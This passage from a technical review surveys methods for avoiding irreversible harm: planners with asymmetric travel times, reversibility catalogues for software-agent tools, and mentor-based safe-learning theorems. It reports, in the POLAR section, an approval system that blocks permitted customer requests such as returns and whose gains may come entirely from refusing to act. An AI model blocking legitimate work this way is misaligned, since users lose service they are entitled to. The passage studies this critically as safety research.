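where y is what really happened and ŷ and ŷ′ are two independent guesses. The first term favours guesses close to the truth, and the second favours guesses that differ from each other. On the ice, always guessing 0.5 scores 0.5, while guessing 0 and 1 equally often scores 0.25. The network therefore does best when half its futures show a fall.

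Seeing the fall is of little use if the planner doesn't count it as serious. An agent under the ice may be physically close to the goal, so measuring distance makes the fall look like progress. Measuring travel time does not help either if the measure is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same time in both directions. Let z be the agent's position on the ice, z′ its position after falling, and g the goal. Falling takes one step, so d(z, z′) ≤ 1, and by symmetry d(z′, z) ≤ 1. Travelling to the goal directly cannot take longer than travelling there through z, so

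d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g)

A permanent fall therefore adds at most one step to the estimated journey.

The planner needs an estimate of travel time that can be short going into a state and very long coming out. Chowdhury and colleagues train one with two opposing rules. The first pushes up the estimated time between pairs of images drawn at random. The second keeps the estimated time between consecutive images in a recording at about 1 or less. If the recordings contain a chain of seven steps from one state to another, the estimate can't rise much above 7. The recordings contain steps from the ice into the water but none back out, so the estimated time from the water to the goal can rise to its cap of about 50 without anyone labeling the fall as a failure.

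The researchers helped the network that generates the futures by selecting some of its training data. They used the simulator's record of positions to find moments when a random outcome was possible, and took half of the training sequences from those moments.

The new planner can also make plans that branch depending on what it observes. In one task, two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, but one is locked at random, and choosing the wrong one adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Walking past a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. The original planner scores a single action sequence, so it counts the 2 extra steps but not the benefit of knowing which door is locked. The new planner can choose a door after checking the switch, so it includes the option value of the detour.

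### Results on nine tasks

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 200 test episodes per task. The last column shows the best of three policies that learned from the same recordings but did not plan.

| Task | Original planner | One predicted future with learned travel time | Full method | Best policy without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice | 75.0 | 77.5 | 99.5 | 67.0 |
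| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0 | 57.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One of two doors locked | 0 | 60.5 | 71.0 | 7.0 |
| Robot arm that breaks on a narrow patch | 60.5 | 67.5 | 92.0 | 78.0 |
| Robot arm that breaks on a wide patch | 57.0 | 69.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| Block that can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 42.0 |
| Pusher that can fall into a pit | 46.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.5 |
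| Cube that can fall into a hole | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The full method averaged 66.8% success, compared with 45.4% for the original planner. Chowdhury and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on the ice, cracked-floor and robot-arm tasks, where the full method averaged 91.4%. Success dropped to 70.1% with only one predicted future, and to 63.4% with ordinary distance in place of travel time. Leaving out branching lowered it only to 88.9%, because a fall in these tasks comes without warning and no observation can prevent it. With branching still left out, replacing the asymmetric travel time with a symmetric one lowered success to 61.1%.

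The last three tasks, which involve moving objects, show that this approach depends on a world model that captures where objects are and a planner that looks far enough ahead. Even with the hazard switched off, a planner using one predicted future never succeeded with the cube and succeeded only 19.5% of the time with the block. The world model's embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and copies the arm's pose in the goal image. With the block, the safe route around the pit is longer than the planner can look ahead.

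The method also treats a permanent loss only as lost time. In the ice example, falling wastes 40 steps compared with crossing safely. If the chance of falling were 20% instead of 50%, crossing would take 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 steps on average, and the planner would accept that risk to save two steps. Falling therefore carries an ordinary finite penalty, whose size depends on the length of the episode. An irreversible harm that doesn't delay the agent, such as breaking a vase that is not in the goal image, may not count at all. The penalty used by Krakovna and colleagues would count the vase, but nobody has made its exact form work at this scale.

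### Listing what software agents can undo

A software agent acts through tools that have names and documentation, so a person can assess each tool before the agent uses it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with AI help for 536 tools on 20 servers, using their five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". They classified 333 tools as "no effect" and 115 as "irreversible". A tool's class can depend on the details of the request, and any unlisted tool counts as irreversible. By default, their software asks for approval before an action unless it is harmless or can be undone exactly.

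People who know the categories can still disagree about how to rate a tool. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, approving AI suggestions for most of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original list and 67 were more severe than it. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, or on who would have to repair it.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the listed ways to undo an action. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, undoing a commit made during a merge restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared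 only those two states would have passed.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The software would have paused all 29, whereas a simple rule that asks before every change would have paused 18. The 11 that the rule missed involved web requests, which only read a page but can leak private data through the address they contact. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule, so identifying irreversible actions did not reduce interruptions.

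Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that looks for a specific way to undo each action. Someone first writes a catalogue for each type of business. It records, for example, that an agent can change a flight booking back but the customer may have to pay the difference in price. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry.
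- A reversal that works only under a stated condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- An action that compensates for the original at some loss scores w × (1 − loss).
- Using up something irreplaceable, or sending something outside the system, scores 0.

POLAR gives a sequence of steps the score of its weakest step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and just passes.

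Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six language models and three types of business. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For an airline, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The actions POLAR blocked most often in retail included returns and exchanges. A customer who asks to return a jacket wants the agent to do something it can't undo, but POLAR's veto can't let the customer's request outweigh an action's low score.

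Even the airline gains may come entirely from refusing to act, rather than from the catalogue. The airline version contains no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change when the researchers restricted it to them. One model still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system in the same set of tests. The benchmark also measures completed tasks, and nobody checked whether the blocked actions would have done harm.

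### Recoveries missing from the record

Chowdhury and colleagues' proof that their travel times are correct assumes that the recordings contain every possible transition. If the agent could climb out of the water but never did so in the recordings, the planner would treat the fall as permanent. Krakovna and colleagues' algorithm likewise counts a state as unreachable until the system has seen a way to reach it.

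Methods that learn from the order of events also struggle with rare recoveries. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a Sokoban position where a player can undo a push against a wall, but needs at least 17 more moves to do it. A player choosing randomly among four moves would produce any given 17-move sequence about once in 17 billion tries. Their estimates were accurate overall, but random play alone would make this push look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only moments within a fixed window, which misses long recoveries, and for applying the same threshold everywhere. Its own method keeps a running estimate of how often the system returns within an adjustable number of steps.

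Hand-written catalogues have the same gap. Of the 1,745 decisions that POLAR blocked, 910 had no acceptable undo sequence in the catalogue, which may only mean that its author had not thought of one. These errors make a system too cautious, which hinders its work but is usually better than too little caution when an outcome may be irreversible.

### Harm that looks reversible

More dangerous errors occur when the system's observations don't show what has been lost. In Chowdhury and colleagues' hazard tasks, the agent or object freezes and turns dark after an irreversible outcome, so every later image shows the damage. Many real losses are less visible. A backup disk, for example, looks the same whether it is full or empty. If the system's observations don't distinguish the two, recordings of normal work with a full disk will appear to show that work can continue as usual after the disk is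 wiped.

A catalogue can record that the disk matters, but it fails when an entry is wrong. Kang and colleagues warn that POLAR may approve an irreversible action if its author lists a way to undo one effect but forgets another effect. The merge problem in Git is a real example of an entry that was correct in ordinary use but wrong in a situation its authors had not listed.

Some changes are easy to undo technically but not socially. Suppose an agent gives a client access to a confidential document and revokes that access an hour later. The access settings are back to what they were, but the client may already have read the document, just as people may have read a public message before it was deleted. A classifier trained on the order of events would probably still rate the action as fully reversible, because recordings of an ordinary office would show people granting and revoking access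 many times.

A person writing a catalogue can anticipate this. Waghmare and Sufi class intentional disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, and POLAR gives it a score of 0. The boundary is still hard to draw. Waghmare and Sufi's rules ignore incidental notifications, such as an automatic email about a changed file, and a reviewer who counts them will put many more actions in the highest class.

Another advantage of a catalogue is that its author can list a disaster before it happens. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their system must visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. The robot arm broke in 21.6% of the episodes recorded for Chowdhury and colleagues' wide-patch task. That many breakages are harmless in a simulator, but few owners of a real arm would accept them.

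## Can a system learn safely when one mistake may be final?

A system that keeps learning after deployment cannot start over after a fatal mistake, so it has to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. Most learning theory does not help, because the usual proofs assume the environment has no traps, rely on resets, or ignore damage already done.

Under any of these assumptions, optimism is a sensible way to explore. An optimistic learner assumes an untried action is as good as the evidence allows, so it tries the action. If the result is bad, the loss is limited and the learner can use what it learned from then on. But if the action leads into a trap, the learner can never use what it learned.

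*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that certain learners end up either destroyed or so restricted that they could not destroy themselves if they tried. The result applies to learners that, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually perform as well as possible from their current position. Such a learner can never rule out that some neglected action has become valuable, so it has to keep trying everything. As a result, any given event, including the learner's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The proof assumes that rewards cannot stay close to their maximum forever, because a learner could stop exploring if they did.

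The theorem applies only to learners that aim to be optimal in every environment. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose Mentee, a learner with a weaker goal. It leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors and cannot come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a reward of 0. The good door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in before it chooses.

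If the agent opens the left door with probability q, its expected loss over 1,000 steps is 1,000 × (1 − q) in world A and 1,000 × q in world B. Whatever q is, the loss is at least 500 in one of the worlds, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of steps. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent can find out which world it is in only by opening a door.

Kosoy makes this argument by swapping the two actions in the example from the first section. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Any guarantee needs something more, such as prior knowledge of the dangers, an option known to be safe, or somebody to ask. Asking one question of a person who knows which door is which reduces the loss to zero in both worlds.

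### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy gave the agent an extra action, delegation, which lets an advisor choose the next move. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small fixed chance of choosing the best long-term action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes the planned action if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates.

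Neither of the two doors passes this test, because for each door there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never open it. The agent therefore delegates to the advisor, whose choice reveals which hypothesis is true.

If the agent plans over roughly h steps, its total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and its number of delegations no faster than h^(1/4), ignoring constant factors. When the horizon lengthens from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the bound on delegations rises only from 10 to 100. The agent can also far outperform an advisor who is safe but clumsy. But the proof covers only finite sets of hypotheses and states, and both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses.

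*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for far more complicated worlds. Its agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models. Because a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, it defers to a mentor when the reward it expects from the mentor's policy is sufficiently higher than its pessimistic estimate for its own. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

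The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before E can refute this model. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Nobody has to define E or know that it is dangerous. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

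1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world and c is its belief in the gloomy model relative to the true one. If w is one in a million and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes the decisions can raise w and make this less extreme.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute this agent's decisions except with very simple models. The theorem applies to welcome events as well as disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic medical agent would avoid being the first to cure a disease. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one.

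### Regret when survival multiplies

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that does not depend on updating beliefs about whole worlds. In each of T rounds, their agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y in situation x avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. As with the survival probabilities in the first section, the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers. The agent's regret is

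R = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action)

If the mentor's choices would have a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout and the agent's have a 95% chance, the regret is 0.03.

The agent never observes μ. This is realistic, because a surgeon sees whether a patient survived but not how likely survival was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As T grows, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor should both approach zero.

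Ordinary online learning has a weaker goal, which is for average regret per round to approach zero. Total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds. The table shows why this is not enough, using an example in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent departs from the mentor's choice in T^(1/3) rounds.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Average added risk per round if each mistake carries a 1% risk | Chance of survival at 1% per mistake | Chance of survival if the risk per mistake is T^(−2/3) |
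|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in a million | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00004 | 0.999 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | practically 0 | 0.9999 |

If every mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the average improves a hundredfold from each row to the next, but catastrophe becomes almost certain. The agent survives only if the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

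The total risk over a whole run decreases as the planned length of the run increases. Later caution does not undo earlier risk, so the total cannot fall during a run, and an agent built for a longer run has to be stricter from the first round.

### When an agent must keep asking

The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the worst case, an agent that asks this rarely will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

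The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 equal sections and a million rounds with situations drawn at random, the agent can ask the mentor 1,000 questions, and the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

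The task here is impossible because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn, even though each wrong action is nearly harmless and similar situations carry similar risks. A standard measure of this is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of two answers. Rules of the form "operate if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off would lead a surgeon to operate at the lower of two readings but not at the higher. In the proof, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

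### Acting in familiar situations

Plaut and colleagues then show that learnable structure makes the task possible. Their positive theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers before the agent has to act.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either this class has a finite VC dimension and the situations arrive with some randomness, or it has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that also covers situations chosen by an opponent.
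- Knowledge transfers between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.
- The agent can measure how far its present situation is from those it has already asked about.

The third assumption is local generalisation. In an example from the follow-up paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable description of the patient must treat the two spots as far apart. The agent does not need to know this description or the value of L, but its measure of distance must reflect them.

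The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

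Without asking, the agent may only repeat an action the mentor took in a similar case. If a patient closely resembles earlier patients on whom the mentor operated, the agent may operate, but it may not send the patient home on the basis of that resemblance. The test also limits the risk that a wrong policy can add. With L at 0.1 and a maximum distance of 0.01, an action that passes adds at most 0.001 to the mentor's own risk.

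For two possible actions and situations described by n numbers, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

where d is the dimension of the policy class and σ measures how evenly the situations are spread. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When n is 1, there are about T^(1/3) mistakes and each adds a risk of about T^(−2/3), which is the case in the last column of the table. A similar result holds for more than two actions.

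A useful agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. One mistake can now lose all the reward in the remaining rounds, up to T in total, where T is the number of rounds. They prove that the reward lost relative to the mentor is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk. If that bound is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss is at most about 100, or 0.01 per round. The agent only needs its average loss per round to approach zero, but it achieves this by keeping the total added risk near zero.

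The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking questions, and reducing the policy class to a manageable set takes a lot of computation. They suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions.

### Learning without a mentor

Many systems will run where no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe option. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees the result, with some noise, only if it acts.

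Familiarity is measured by distance from a central point where acting is known to be worthwhile. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss grows steadily as situations become less familiar. The situations are independent draws from one distribution.

Two theorems show when caution is necessary and when it is not enough. In the first, if the distribution produces very strange situations so often that their average distance is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. In the second, if every situation is at distance T, no algorithm can succeed. For example, with L = 1 and T = 1,000, acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Trying once in the bad case gives a regret of 999, and never trying in the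 good case gives a regret of 1,000.

Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the centre and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until it has evidence that acting there is harmful. It can learn by ordinary trial and error within the region because the possible loss is limited. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single trial can lose at most a little more than 14.

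The regret bound has one part for learning inside the region, which grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) apart from logarithms, and another for opportunities missed outside it. For any fixed distribution, both parts approach zero when averaged over rounds, but the improvement can be very slow if strange situations are common. When the chance of exceeding a distance r falls only as 1/r, the agent abstains outside the region in about 7% of rounds in a run of a million rounds and nearly 4% in a run of a trillion.

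A longer run (a larger T) enlarges the trusted region here, because the agent has more time to earn back a loss. With a mentor, it had the opposite effect, lowering the distance at which the agent must ask. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any error stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. The theorem therefore covers very large losses, but not a death or a trap that later reward could never make up for. They suggest traps as a topic for further work.

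All these bounds weaken quickly as situations become more complex. The next table shows how many rounds it takes before each bound guarantees a rate of 1%, using only the leading power of T. For the algorithms with a mentor, the rate is the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor. For the algorithm without one, it is the average regret per round.

| Numbers describing a situation | With a mentor, 2024 algorithm | With a mentor, 2025 algorithm | Without a mentor |
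|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁴⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Including constants and logarithms would change these figures, often for the worse. The figures also come from worst-case bounds, so a real task with more regular structure may be much easier. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, and for inputs that large the theorems show that safe learning is possible in principle but don't guarantee it within a realistic time.

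### Mentors who make mistakes

An agent whose guarantee is relative to a mentor may be no safer than that mentor, even with zero regret. A mentor with a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round will almost certainly cause one within 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. This condition is reasonable for surgery, where trained surgeons exist, but harder to meet for work that no human has done before.

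It also matters that the mentor in the theorems chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who watches an agent and steps in may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet might be very unlikely to carry out that sequence themselves, simply because it is complicated. The approval systems for software agents in the previous section lack this protection because they show people an action the agent has chosen.

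### Recognising the unfamiliar

The algorithms with a mentor also need a reliable measure of familiarity, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. A neural network turns each input into a list of internal features, and many detectors estimate novelty from the distance between features or from the network's uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measures familiarity. A network learns only the features that help with its training task, so an entirely new kind of input can produce features similar to those of familiar inputs.

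In one test, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A detector based on feature distance scored 0.537 at distinguishing the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger networks trained on a thousand classes had the same problem. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not cleanly separate the harder sets using the networks' features, so no distance measured on those features could have done so either.

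Local generalisation requires only that situations close together carry similar risks, so the agent doesn't have to recognise every new category. Mistaking a dog for a cat does no harm if the right action is the same for both. The mistake becomes dangerous when the network has discarded the feature that makes a new situation risky, and the agent cannot check for this itself.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, directly tested asking for help. In 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, an agent trained on one set of tasks faced unfamiliar ones. At any step it could hand control to an expert it had never worked with, but it was penalized for doing so. The researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over, and none came first in more than 3 environments. Handing over at random, with a suitably chosen probability,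 beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the agent's uncertainty did better than a dedicated novelty detector in 10.

To see how much the existing methods could improve, Danesh and colleagues also trained handover policies with access to the expert and the test tasks. These policies did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the existing methods had missed better moments to ask for help. The benchmark's score is average reward minus a penalty for asking for help. This makes random asking look better than it would where a mistake is final, because an agent that asks at a random half of all steps gets no help at about half of the steps where a mistake would be fatal.

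### When holding back does the harm

The mentor-free theorem requires abstention to be safe, and developers often make a similar assumption. *SIGMA* uses a specification (a written description of how a language model should behave) under which the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for a lower risk of irreversible harm. *SIGMA* (2026) states that "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". The specification allows for a few cases in which this will be wrong.

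Those cases can be serious. A patient may die from an operation or from the lack of one, so abstaining may also be fatal. An agent that cannot tell which danger it faces, and has nobody to ask, faces the two-door problem again, and no rule for abstaining can guarantee a good result.

The model with a mentor handles this better because it treats doing nothing as just another action, which the mentor can advise against. However, the mentor has to answer within the round. If a surgeon takes an hour to reply about a patient who has ten minutes, the agent has in effect chosen not to operate. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do when no answer comes in time, and for some patients the safer default will be to act.

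## What do systems learn when disasters are rare in the data?

Suppose a disaster occurs once in 100,000 decisions. A record of 200,000 decisions contains two disasters on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99999^200,000, or 13.5%. A system that learns only from a record without disasters has no evidence that the disaster can happen.

As with the earlier calibration tests, n trials without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which was more than the humanoid's entire training.

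### From a small count to a price

The next table shows what a learner might conclude from 200,000 decisions if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Disasters in the record | Chance of such a record | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 4 or more | 14% | 2 or more |

The estimates are correct on average, but a developer usually has only one record. Shorter records give more lopsided estimates. When each record covers 50,000 decisions, 61% of records contain no disaster, and the rest give an estimate at least twice the true rate.

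These errors also affect the penalty that a constrained learner places on harm. Suppose the limit is one disaster in 200,000 decisions, the system causes one in 100,000, and the Lagrangian method updates the penalty after every 10,000 decisions. About 90% of these batches contain no disaster, and each clean batch lowers the penalty unless it is already zero. A batch with one disaster raises it by 19 times as much. The penalty tends to rise, as it should, but it moves in rare jumps with long declines between them. It also starts at zero and stays there until the first disaster, so until then the system trains with no penalty for harm. There is a 37% chance that the first 100,000 decisions include no disaster.

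### Simulating disasters more often

If a simulator can produce disasters on demand, the learner does not have to wait for them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raised the rate of rare events in a simulator and corrected for the change with importance sampling. This method weights each simulated step by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. If the real rate is ε and the simulated rate is ε̂, the weights are

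ε / ε̂ when the event happens, and (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) when it does not

Suppose the real disaster rate is 1 in 100,000 decisions, the simulated rate is 1 in 10, and each disaster causes a loss of 1 million. The true expected loss is 10 per decision. In the simulator, each disaster is weighted by 0.0001, so it counts as a loss of 100 and the average loss per decision is still 10. With 1,000 simulated decisions, the standard error of this estimate is about 9% of the true value. With 200,000 decisions at the real disaster rate, it would be 71%.

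The algorithm also sets the simulated rate of rare events by estimating how much of a state's long-run value comes from them and simulating them in about that proportion. On small random environments with an event rate of 1 in 1,000, the rare-event algorithm was more accurate than a standard algorithm that received 2,300 real steps for each step of the rare-event algorithm. Frank and colleagues then tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where any broken link would cut off part of the network. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm raised this to about once in 54 days and soon settled on an estimate of the network's value, while the standard algorithm's estimates fluctuated widely for much longer.

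In both tests, the algorithm only evaluated a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) prepares a computer network for server failures by using the same weights in Q-learning, which also learns which actions to take. Ciosek and Whiteson's (2016) algorithm learned which conditions to simulate more often while it improved the policy.

Frank and colleagues assume that the designer knows the real rate of rare events, that the simulator lets the designer change it, and that the events occur independently of the agent's actions. If the real rate is ten times what the designer believes, every simulated disaster gets a tenth of the weight it should have, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. It is reasonable to assume independence for a broken cable or a gust of wind, but not when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

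### Balanced data and corrected odds

Developers who train a classifier often balance the data, so that half of the examples are disasters. This gives the classifier more chances to learn what distinguishes them, but it also teaches it that disasters are common. The remedy is to correct the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

corrected odds = reported odds × (real odds of a disaster / odds in the training data)

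The pump monitor from earlier should pause the pump when the probability of failure is above 0.001. If failures occur in 1 of every 100,000 cases but make up half of the training data, the odds of failure are 1 in training and about 0.00001 in reality. The correction therefore divides the reported odds by about 100,000.

| Probability the monitor reports | Reported odds | Corrected probability | Should it pause the pump? |
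|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00001 | No |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.00009 | No |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.00099 | No, but only just |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.0099 | Yes |

The correction raises the reported failure probability above which the monitor pauses the pump from 0.001 to about 0.99. Without it, the monitor would pause the pump even when the real chance of failure, given the evidence, was one in 100 million.

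The correction depends on the real failure rate, which the developer may not know well. If the only evidence is two failures in 200,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 per 100,000. A reported probability of 0.99 could then mean a real probability from 0.00012 to 0.0036, and the threshold of 0.001 lies inside that range.

It also assumes that balancing changed only the mix of examples, so that the failures in the training data resemble those that will occur when the monitor is in use. If a developer fills half of the data with thousands of copies of two recorded failures, the classifier still has only two distinct failures to learn from. It may learn to predict failure from incidental details, such as the pump's serial number or the time of day.

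### Replaying rare events

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps in a buffer and train on batches drawn uniformly at random. If one of 100,000 stored steps is a disaster, it will appear in about one of every 390 batches of 256 steps. Prioritised replay draws a step more often if the learner predicted its result badly. If the disaster's prediction error is 1,000 times that of any other step, the disaster can make up about 1% of the draws, or two to three per batch. Importance weights then shrink each copy's effect to about a thousandth, so the average update is the same as with uniform sampling, but updates vary much less between batches.

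Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The cost combined the average risk to everyone on the road, how unequally that risk was spread, and the worst harm a collision could do. It was almost always near zero during training, with occasional spikes. The algorithm used prioritised replay, which gave priority to steps where it had badly predicted either the reward or the cost.

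They then tested the car on 75 new scenes and compared it with versions that had parts removed. The table shows the average risk the car posed to other road users, calculated from the probability and severity of a collision.

| Version | Risk to others, cost limit 0.6 | Risk to others, cost limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| Without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.134 |
| Without memory of earlier observations | 0.213 | 0.166 |
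| Cost as a penalty, no limit | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Ordinary driving reward only | 0.398 | 0.398 |

Prioritised replay helped under both limits here, but not in every setting. When the cost covered only the car's own risk and the limit was 0.75, the system imposed less risk on others without prioritised replay (0.128) than with it (0.157). Risk also varied a lot between scenes. Only the full system settled within the limit of 1.0 during training, but Li and Okhrin report no violation rates for the 75 test scenes.

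Their cost is also easier to learn from than a count of crashes. It uses predictions of where other vehicles will go, so a near miss has a cost even when nobody is hurt. This gives the learner many more useful examples, provided that whatever causes near misses also causes crashes.

### Why learned estimates of harm run low

A learner can underestimate harm even when its data contains many examples of it. Suppose two actions would each cause 10 units of harm, and the learner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but a learner trying to reduce harm picks the action with the lower estimate, which averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8. The learner then uses this figure to estimate the harm of earlier steps, so the error carries over to those estimates.

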